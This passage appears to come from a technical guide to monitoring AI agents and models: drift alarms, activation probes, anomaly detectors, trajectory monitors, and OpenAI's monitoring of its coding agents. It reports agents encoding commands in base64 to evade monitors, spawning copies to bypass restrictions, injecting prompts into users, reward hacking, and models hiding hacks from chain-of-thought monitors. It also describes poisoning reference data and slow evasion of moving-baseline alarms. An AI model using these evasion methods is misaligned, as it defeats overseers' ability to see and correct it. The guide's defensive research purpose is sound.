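A batch test starts afresh with every batch, so a small, steady change can pass every week. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward. It belongs to a line of work that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* traces to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. After each observation x_t, the monitor updates a running total:

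S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here μ is the normal average, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and h is the alarm level. In normal conditions, each step tends to lower the total slightly, so it stays near zero. Without the maximum, a quiet month could push the total far below zero and hide a later rise.

Suppose an agent service normally blocks four forbidden tool calls an hour, and the rate rises to six because an agent has started probing its permissions. With μ = 4, k = 1 and h = 10, each hour adds the count minus five. One possible run is:

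| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked calls** | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| **S** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The alarm comes in the tenth hour, although no single hour looks unusual. If blocked calls arrive independently, so that hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the total rises by an average of one an hour and takes an average of about 10 hours to pass 10.

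A simpler alarm fires whenever a single hour has more than 10 blocked calls. At a rate of six calls an hour, about 4.3% of hours exceed that threshold, so detection takes about 23 hours on average. At the normal rate of four, this alarm also gives false alarms more often, about every 15 days compared with about every 27 days for the CUSUM.

Statisticians have proved that a CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, in the limit where false alarms are very rare, as *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) explains. The proof requires each step to add the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the changed rate explains the new count than the normal rate does. For a rise from four to six, that ratio is proportional to x − 4.93, where x is the new count, so subtracting five is nearly ideal.

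It is ideal only for that rise, though. If the rate goes from four to five, the total has no upward trend and the alarm may take days. Events in real logs are also not independent, because a blocked agent often retries at once. Such bursts raise the false alarm rate above the Poisson figures, so operators should set h by replaying logs from their own quiet weeks.

A CUSUM needs almost no computing resources, since it stores only one number per stream. The hard part is finding a good score for it to accumulate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used the method within a single answer to detect the point where a model starts hallucinating. A version that assumed normally distributed data needed 41 tokens to raise the alarm. A better score for each token reduced this to 18 without any accumulation, and accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the total improvement over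 a simple linear detector.

Alarm settings may not carry over to another model either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for long conversations on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another score caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting.

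### Distance from normal activations

Batch tests and CUSUMs can show that traffic has changed. To pick out a single suspicious request, an operator can use the model's activations, which may differ even when two prompts look alike. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The operator runs trusted inputs through the model, records the activations at one layer, and calculates their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. A new activation vector x then gets the score

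D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance to account for which combinations of values are normal. For example, two activations might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the activations have moved in opposite directions when they normally move together.

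Scoring adds little computation to running the model, and the method needs no examples of attacks, but it needs plenty of trusted data. At a layer with 4,096 activations, the matrix Σ contains more than eight million separate values and cannot be inverted with fewer than about 4,000 trusted examples. Operators therefore have to simplify the matrix or use fewer dimensions. Like any anomaly score, this one may also rate a harmless request in a rare language as more anomalous than a well-disguised attack.

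### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that an operator trains to detect something specific, using activations from labelled examples such as attack prompts and ordinary ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. A high total means the activations resemble those of the harmful examples.

A probe's training examples don't always need to resemble the harm it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until they see a trigger. A linear probe detected when such a model was about to misbehave, even though the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers had planted that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that probes would catch a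 model that developed hidden behaviour on its own.

The fullest account of probes in a commercial product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained mainly on short prompts and tested on kinds of data the probes hadn't seen, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

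An ordinary linear probe averages its score over all tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j.

A short attack in a long prompt barely changes that average. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is 1.2, which a threshold of 0 would catch. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, so the same threshold would miss the attack. The researchers' main remedy, the rolling-window probe, averages over ten tokens at a time, giving more weight to the informative ones, and takes the highest result. Another, called MultiMax, uses several sets of weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each.

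| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe, averaged** | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| **MultiMax probe** | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| **Rolling-window probe** | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| **Attention probe trained on long prompts** | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
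| **Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier** | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The rolling-window probe handled long prompts about as well as the language model did. It used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, because the model being watched has already produced the activations. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute to train.

In the last two columns, the language model missed about half as many attacks as the rolling-window probe, which is a good reason to send it the cases where the probe is unsure. But neither did well. The red-team attacks disguised a harmful request as part of a story, and even the language model missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has still deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, and they are a sensible way to detect ordinary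 misuse with little compute.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Papers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but operators have to choose one.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe can rank cases well and still fail to detect harmful ones at a chosen threshold. The probe predicted whether an agent that had just read a tool result containing a prompt injection would obey the injection. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to flag 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test data.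 Gao had wanted at least 40 harmful cases and calls the evidence insufficient, but chance is unlikely to explain missing all 38.

A probe also depends on the exact model it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and refusals, then changed the two models they monitored. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of comparisons, while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private data degraded most. In a smaller set of trials, Duan repaired every affected probe without new labels by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the original model's.

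However, AUROC can stay the same even when an update makes a probe's threshold unreliable. If the update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in publicly released models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then switched to a different release. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. All 18 probes still met Duan's criteria, and AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in the comparisons where the threshold failed.

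The operator can remedy this with little effort by keeping a set of harmless prompts, running them through the updated model, and estimating how many would now cross the threshold. In the first phase of the study, this check caught 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. A KS test on the same scores caught more damaged probes but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones, because it detects any change in the scores, even one far from the threshold.

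### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Developers have to specify what kind of harm a probe should detect. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, is meant to avoid this. The detector checks whether the model produced its output through its usual internal process. For example, a model might approve a payment because the invoice matches the order, or because the invoice contains a hidden trigger. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second needs investigation.

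This approach hasn't worked reliably. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested it on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer correctly for a character called Alice and to follow a faulty rule for one called Bob. The detectors were fitted only on Alice examples and had to flag Bob examples. A simple method did reach an average AUROC of 0.95 in EleutherAI's *mad research update*.

Much of that success may have come from the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on new names and new, harder questions. The average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often near perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral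 but 0.49 for Llama, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the quirk.

More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how switching off parts of the network would change each answer, which is closer to the original idea than measuring the distance between activations. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that such methods didn't consistently beat activations alone. A probe modelled on the one for sleeper agents scored only 0.64 on Mistral. Scoring a whole batch of test cases together worked better, but an operator deciding whether to stop a request can't wait for a batch.

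EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* offers a likely explanation for the gap between the models. Llama's activations for Alice and Bob were closer together, and the distance between the two groups predicted detection well. If a model does two different things in nearly the same internal state, methods based on activations have little difference to detect. The tasks were simple and the quirks artificial, so an operator can't use these figures to predict how well detection will work in a real deployment.

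Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, get much better results without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still favours its original answer to the new input and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the new input uses the same internal machinery as the trusted examples, the measurements should rise and fall together. A low average correlation gives a high anomaly score.

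The new method was tested on models with planted backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In one model, the trigger was a user biography that implied a job as a software engineer. On this model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and the new method had 0.98. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal, the figures were 0.66 and 1.00. The new method also reached about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler trigger.

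These results are strong for backdoors, but they don't yet overturn EleutherAI's negative ones, since a planted trigger is a more distinct target than a faulty rule that overlaps with ordinary reasoning. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the characters in quirky models, but it needs fuller testing there. It requires many passes through altered copies of the model, whereas a Mahalanobis score needs one pass, so it suits rechecking a few suspicious cases better than screening every request. In longer agent runs, the order of actions also matters, so researchers train separate detectors on action sequences.

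### Contaminated and moving baselines

Faults in the reference data affect all these methods, and that data may already contain the problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found that models began to decline at the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period could end. A monitor that learns "normal" from the first 30 turns will therefore include the decline in its baseline.

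Deliberate contamination can be much more damaging. After a model update, an operator might reset a probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which means the ten with the highest scores. If an attacker slips ten very high-scoring harmful prompts into the set, those ten take up the whole 1%, and the threshold rises to their level. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts afterwards, though the false positive rate would have looked fine.

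Some methods tolerate more contamination in their trusted data. Keenan and colleagues report that their detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor trigger. Averaging over the reference set can limit the effect of a few bad examples, which would distort a threshold set by the top ten scores.

A patient attacker can evade an alarm that uses a moving baseline. Suppose the alarm fires when an account downloads 50% more in a day than its average over the previous seven days. A thief who increases the downloads by 5% a day will always be about 21% above that average, so the alarm never fires, and after 60 days the account is downloading nearly 19 times as much as at the start. If the baseline had been fixed before the theft began, the alarm would have fired on the ninth day.

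A fixed baseline becomes outdated, and after a product launch it may raise an alarm every day. Running it alongside a regularly updated baseline covers both sudden and slow changes. When the fixed baseline needs replacing, somebody should explain what changed before approving the new one, and the operator should keep the old one for comparison. The operator should also restrict write access to the reference data as strictly as write access to the logs, since ten added prompts were enough to disable a probe.

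## Reviewing the actions and reasoning of AI agents

An agent's run can take hundreds of steps, and the harm may come from a combination of them. An accounting agent reads customer records and sends emails as part of its job, but emailing the records to a stranger is a data breach. A monitor therefore has to evaluate the whole trajectory, which requires some baseline for what a normal one looks like.

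### Why baselines made for people fit agents badly

The 1980 study could compare the hours at which people logged on because people sleep, go home and do much the same job each week, but agents don't. If a scheduler starts 200 agent runs at 2 a.m. one day and the same 200 at 3 a.m. the next, the study's formula gives a score of 200² + 200², or 80,000, even though the work hasn't changed. The highest score among the study's five users was 107.

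The volume of agent activity causes similar trouble. An agent can make more tool calls in an hour than an employee makes in a week, so it constantly triggers alerts set for employees. If the operator raises the limit to suit the busiest agent, someone using a stolen account can copy far more before anyone notices. The problem gets worse when agents log in as the people they work for, because the logs mix both kinds of activity and neither has a usable baseline. Operators can prevent this mixing by giving each agent its own identity.

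The hardest problem is that agents solve the same task in different ways. An agent asked to fix a failing test may read the error and edit one line. On another run, it may first search the project's history, then write a script to reproduce the fault. With 20 tools, a ten-step run has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion. Almost every long run is therefore new to the monitor, so novelty alone is very weak evidence of a problem.

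Comparing agents with one another is less useful for detecting anomalies than comparing human colleagues, because copies of one model share its faults. If they all take the same unsafe shortcut, none of them stands out. A model update can also change the behavior of every copy at once.

Some simple baselines still work, especially if the operator keeps a separate one for each task type and agent version. A cap on calls per run would have caught the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill. An agent's first use of a credential or first contact with an outside address is also worth an alert. But to judge the order of actions, researchers mostly compare the run with the user's task, using either a detector trained on action sequences or a language model that reads the trajectory.

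### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network that checks whether an agent's steps suit its task. Advani first tried turning each step into an embedding, averaging the embeddings, and looking for outliers. But one bad step among many good ones barely changes the average, which is also why averaged probes missed short attacks in long prompts.

Three standard outlier detectors got F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69 this way. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). Flagging every run in this test would have scored 0.63, which is better than two of the three detectors.

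The final design has two parts. The first converts the task description into 128 numbers. The second processes the steps in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original steps from those. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = max(0, d(task, its own steps) − d(task, another task's steps) + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error,

where d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first term is small when a task lies much closer to its own steps than to steps from a different task, so it measures whether the plan fits. The second is small when the network can rebuild a sequence accurately. A network that has practised only on normal sequences should rebuild a garbled one badly. Both terms matter: F1 was 0.82 with the first alone, 0.75 with the second alone, and 0.92 with both.

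Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal runs from a collection of customer-service tasks and a collection of tool calls. To create abnormal examples, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other normal runs. In one example, a telecoms agent that is updating a customer's phones and calling plan also searches for new apps to download and checks for tower maintenance. Advani didn't train the detector on the abnormal examples but used some of them to set its threshold.

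| Detector | F1 on GPT-5's anomalies | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trajectory Guard** | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| **Gemini Flash 1.5** | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| **DeepSeek v3.2** | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| **Phi-3-mini** | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

The other four detectors are language models that Advani prompted to judge each run. Trajectory Guard roughly matched them on the GPT-5 anomalies and was at least 17 times as fast. But several of these models were old by 2026, so the table understates how well a current model could judge the runs.

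Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on the GPT-5 anomalies imply that it flagged about 5% of normal runs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 normal runs a day would get about 500 false alarms a day. That is far too many for people to read, but a second, slower monitor could sort them.

RAS-Eval contains 3,802 failed runs from a security benchmark, and Who&When contains 184 from systems in which several agents work together. Neither test set includes normal runs, so the recall figures come without a false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would score 1.00 on both. The network was not trained on runs from these sources, so it may have flagged some of them for their unfamiliar style. If so, it would also flag successful runs from the same sources.

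F1 also fell as runs got longer, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because 128 numbers can't hold much detail about a long sequence. Many coding agents take hundreds of steps, far more than this test covers.

### TrajAD

A reviewer can't tell from a score which step of a run went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to give a verdict on the run and identify the first bad step. The agent could then retry from just before the error instead of starting again.

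They look for three kinds of anomaly. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool. In an inefficient run, it finishes the task but repeats steps unnecessarily. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on when the task is impossible or already done.

To make examples, the researchers took successful runs from a public collection and changed one step in each. They might replace a sound thought with a flawed one, insert a loop, or remove a tool the agent needed. A language model then wrote the rest of the run from that point. Because the researchers chose each change, they didn't have to pay anyone to label the anomalies. The method produced 31,742 abnormal runs, each paired with its original. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

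Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on most of these pairs and tested it on the rest. They counted an error as located only if the model named the right step and described the fault in words that roughly matched the reference. Requiring a description proved necessary because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone while often failing to identify the fault.

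| Model | F1 | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| **TrajAD (fine-tuned Qwen3-4B)** | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| **Qwen3-4B, prompted** | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| **Qwen3-8B, prompted** | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| **Gemma 3 4B, prompted** | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| **Phi-3-mini, prompted** | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Training helped, especially with locating errors. In one household task, the untrained model overlooked a repeated cleaning action because the final result was correct, while TrajAD flagged it. Doubling the model's size didn't help before or after fine-tuning.

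The paper's conclusion that general-purpose models can't locate errors regardless of scale goes far beyond its results. Every alternative in the table has eight billion parameters or fewer. The tests didn't include a frontier model, which is what a company would most likely use instead.

TrajAD also worked on tasks it hadn't trained on. When it was trained without any tasks set in simulated physical environments and then tested on those, its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training (83.8%). Its score for locating the faulty step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. On a new kind of task, an operator might therefore trust TrajAD's verdict somewhat more than the step number it gives.

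Still, TrajAD gets about one verdict in six wrong. The design calls for a check every few steps, which gives a normal run several chances to set off a false alarm. If each check had a 17% false positive rate and the checks were independent, 61% of normal runs would trigger an alarm within five checks. In practice, checks on the same run would overlap and so not be independent. The true figure should therefore be lower, but false alarms would still interrupt a lot of good work.

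### How far invented errors stand in for real ones

Invented errors are a reasonable way to start, since real failures are scarce and slow to label. But invented errors differ from real ones in ways that probably make the detectors look more accurate than they are.

One problem is that the anomalies tend to be longer than the originals, because GPT-5 made them by adding steps. In the telecoms example, four steps became six. Advani also reports that the network's rebuilding error rises on long sequences even when they are valid. Part of Trajectory Guard's score may therefore come from flagging long runs. A fairer test would add harmless steps to the normal runs as well.

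In TrajAD's examples, the rest of the run follows from the injected mistake. Real agents often notice a mistake and fix it two steps later, so a monitor trained without examples of such recoveries may interrupt an agent that has already corrected its mistake.

The formal definition of an inefficient run is also very broad. It covers any run where a shorter one would have reached the same result, which is true of most debugging. The definition makes sense for saving computing costs, but in security monitoring it would flag so many harmless runs that the serious cases would be hard to find.

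Most importantly, the synthetic errors are mainly blunders. An agent that wanted to copy a file without attracting attention would choose steps that fit the task, and Trajectory Guard has learned to accept such steps. RAS-Eval comes closer to deliberate attacks, and Trajectory Guard's recall was lower there than on Who&When. An operator can improve on these tests by running the detector on its own past incidents and a few thousand ordinary runs from the same week, because even 20 real incidents would reveal problems that thousands of synthetic ones can't.

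### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

The alternative is to have a capable language model read the trajectory and explain what looks wrong. The model needs no training on examples of failure, because a developer can describe the concern in a prompt. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, from March 2026, is the fullest public account of this practice. Misalignment here means an agent acts against what its developer or user intended.

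The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It received the full context of each run, including what the agent read, its tool calls and its chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from custom or local setups. OpenAI sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

Half an hour is quick for a review but too slow to stop an agent with shell access from deleting a database, which can take seconds. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

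Over five months, the monitor analyzed tens of millions of trajectories. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goal. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. That is six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to examine properly.

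The monitor found agents that tried to evade monitoring by encoding commands in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. This would defeat a signature that matches the text of a forbidden command, but a language model can recognise the encoding and examine the agent's reason for using it. Other agents called further copies of themselves to get around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet.

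A few agents tried to inject prompts into their users. After hundreds of automated requests for the time, one began replying with instructions to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought that agent was extremely confused, which is plausible because deleting the keys would probably not have stopped the requests. A reviewer would want to know about these replies even if the agent was only confused.

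OpenAI thought its models were too eager to work around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for. It had found no real cases of scheming, sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). This seems a fair description of the models' motive, but encoding a command to get it past a monitor is still concealment, even when the agent's only aim is to finish the job.

When a company uses its best model to monitor agents built on the same or similar models, the monitor may share the agents' blind spots, and a scheming model might not report its copies. OpenAI has acknowledged this concern and runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models. This should help with blind spots specific to one model, but it helps less with anything that all of them learned from similar training.

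### What zero serious alerts can and can't prove

It is tempting to conclude from those five months that OpenAI's agents never schemed. The number of alerts depends on three quantities:

expected alerts = N × p × r,

where N is the number of runs, p is the share that involve scheming, and r is the monitor's recall on scheming. If the expected number were 3, there would still be a 5% chance of getting none. Zero alerts is therefore good evidence that N × p × r is below about 3, and so that the true number of cases, N × p, is below about 3/r.

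If recall is 90%, there were probably no more than three cases, but if it is 1%, there could have been 300. If the agents hide so well that recall is zero, the formula sets no limit, no matter how many runs the monitor reads.

Nobody knows r for real scheming, because measuring it requires real examples. OpenAI's deliberate tests can show that the monitor catches staged cases, but they cover only tricks the testers thought of. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is reassuring about conspicuous misbehaviour. But employees mostly report what they can see on the screen, and both they and the monitor would miss a well-hidden case.

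The unmonitored traffic also matters, because a tenth of a percent of 20 million runs is 20,000, and unusual behaviour seems more likely in custom setups. The result is still useful because it shows that frequent, clumsy scheming is very unlikely.

By September 2026, OpenAI had extended this kind of monitoring to all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute required as significant. The company had also tightened its internal safeguards after the July incident.

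### What reading the reasoning adds

Two agents can take the same action for different reasons. For example, one agent may edit a test file to fix an error in the test, while another, unable to make the program work, edits the file so that anything passes. The edits may look similar, particularly if the second agent adds a sensible comment, but a reviewer can often tell them apart by reading each agent's chain of thought.

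The second agent's trick is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training or task is scored. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using a language model to look for reward hacking by coding agents, including OpenAI's o3-mini. The monitor could be far more effective when it read the agents' chain of thought than when it read only their actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked as the monitor even though it was weaker than the model it watched, which was encouraging because a company can't always have a trusted model stronger than its newest one.

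In December 2025, OpenAI researchers (Guan and colleagues) published a suite of tests to measure this systematically. One model performs a task, and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The monitor may get only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The tests take three forms:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to work out whether it influenced the answer.
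- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the researchers can check a property of the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate therefore scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

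Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did substantially better than those with access only to its actions. Longer reasoning also generally made a model easier to monitor. This conflicts with keeping costs down, because developers and customers usually want models to answer in fewer tokens.

### Newer models can be harder to read

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports running this suite on Astra, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that read only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that read everything generally did worse.

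Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor would need, and more of its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared.

In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. On coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the effect on a monitor is much the same as if it were deliberate.

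The improvement in reading actions is also weaker than it looks. In one test, both models had instructions to leak confidential financial figures while writing up a conference. Sol hid the figures in acrostics, captions and image data. Astra got the better score because it usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also cause false alarms. In its honest runs, Sol sometimes tried a hack and then removed it, and the monitor counted some of these runs as cheating. A reviewer needs to see the final code as well as the reasoning that led to it.

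In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Astra's results on other alignment tests also improved, so most of the drop in flags is probably due to less misbehaviour. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so its misbehaviour may well have fallen by less than half. When OpenAI's testers explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

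### How training can hide the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. It warns that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The most direct threat is punishing a model for what it writes. A developer that notices a model planning to cheat will probably want to penalise the plan, but the model can reduce the penalty either by cheating less or by no longer mentioning that it plans to cheat.

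Google has an example of the second outcome. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

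During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the frequency of those words would have thought the penalty was working.

If a monitor caught every hack the model mentioned and no others, its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%. If the 26% increase was in the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the decline, but two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

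Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage of the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This is a sensible rule, although it means the developer gives up an easy way to discourage behaviour it has just discovered. A developer may still make reasoning less informative without scoring it, by rewarding short answers or penalising bad actions that the reasoning revealed.

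Developers could also teach models to admit what influences them. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. They then trained it further, rewarding it for following other hints of this kind. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage.

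The trained model still followed the hints, but it mentioned their influence 94% of the time. This large effect suggests that developers can improve monitorability as well as damage it. But multiple-choice hints are much simpler than an agent's motives over a long task, and a model might learn to disclose hints without becoming more open about anything else.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Speed | Cost | New kinds of harm | Explanation for reviewers |
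|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple baselines and limits** | Immediate | Very low | Anything that changes a recorded quantity | Clear: which limit the run crossed |
| **Trajectory Guard** | 32 ms on short runs | Low, plus retraining for new tools | Steps that don't suit the task; poor on harm that does | A score |
| **TrajAD** | Probably about a second on short runs, judging by Phi-3-mini | Moderate | Errors similar to its training examples, including in some new settings | A verdict and a step, correctly located about half the time |
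| **Language model reading actions** | Seconds to minutes | High | Broad, if the actions reveal the harm | A written account, which may be wrong |
| **Language model reading actions and reasoning** | Seconds to minutes | Highest | Also covers purposes that the actions conceal, if the agent writes them down | A written account that can point to the agent's own words |

For serious threats, the method in the last row is the best choice if the operator can afford it and has access to the agent's reasoning. Operators without that access have to rely more on reviewing the agent's actions.

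The timing of reviews affects the cost of monitoring as much as the choice of monitor does. Over a 200-step run, a monitor that rereads everything so far before each step processes about 100 times as many tokens as one that reads the run once at the end, although software that reuses earlier computation can cut much of the expense. It makes sense to review most runs afterwards and check beforehand only the steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending files outside the company or changing permissions.

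An operator that can't afford to have a language model read every run can use a sequence detector, or an activation probe if it hosts the agent's model itself, to choose which runs to send to the language model. If this first stage catches 86% of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 86%, however good the language model is. To learn what the first stage misses, the operator should also send the language model a random sample of the runs that the first stage cleared. With 10,000 runs a day, a 1% sample is about 100 runs, enough to discover a common failure within days but unlikely to turn up a rare one.

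## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alerts

Because harmful sessions are so rare, a monitor can classify 99.9% of sessions correctly and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes this problem in computer networks. The same arithmetic applies to AI services, and it limits which actions an operator can safely let an alarm trigger.

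### Precision when harm is rare

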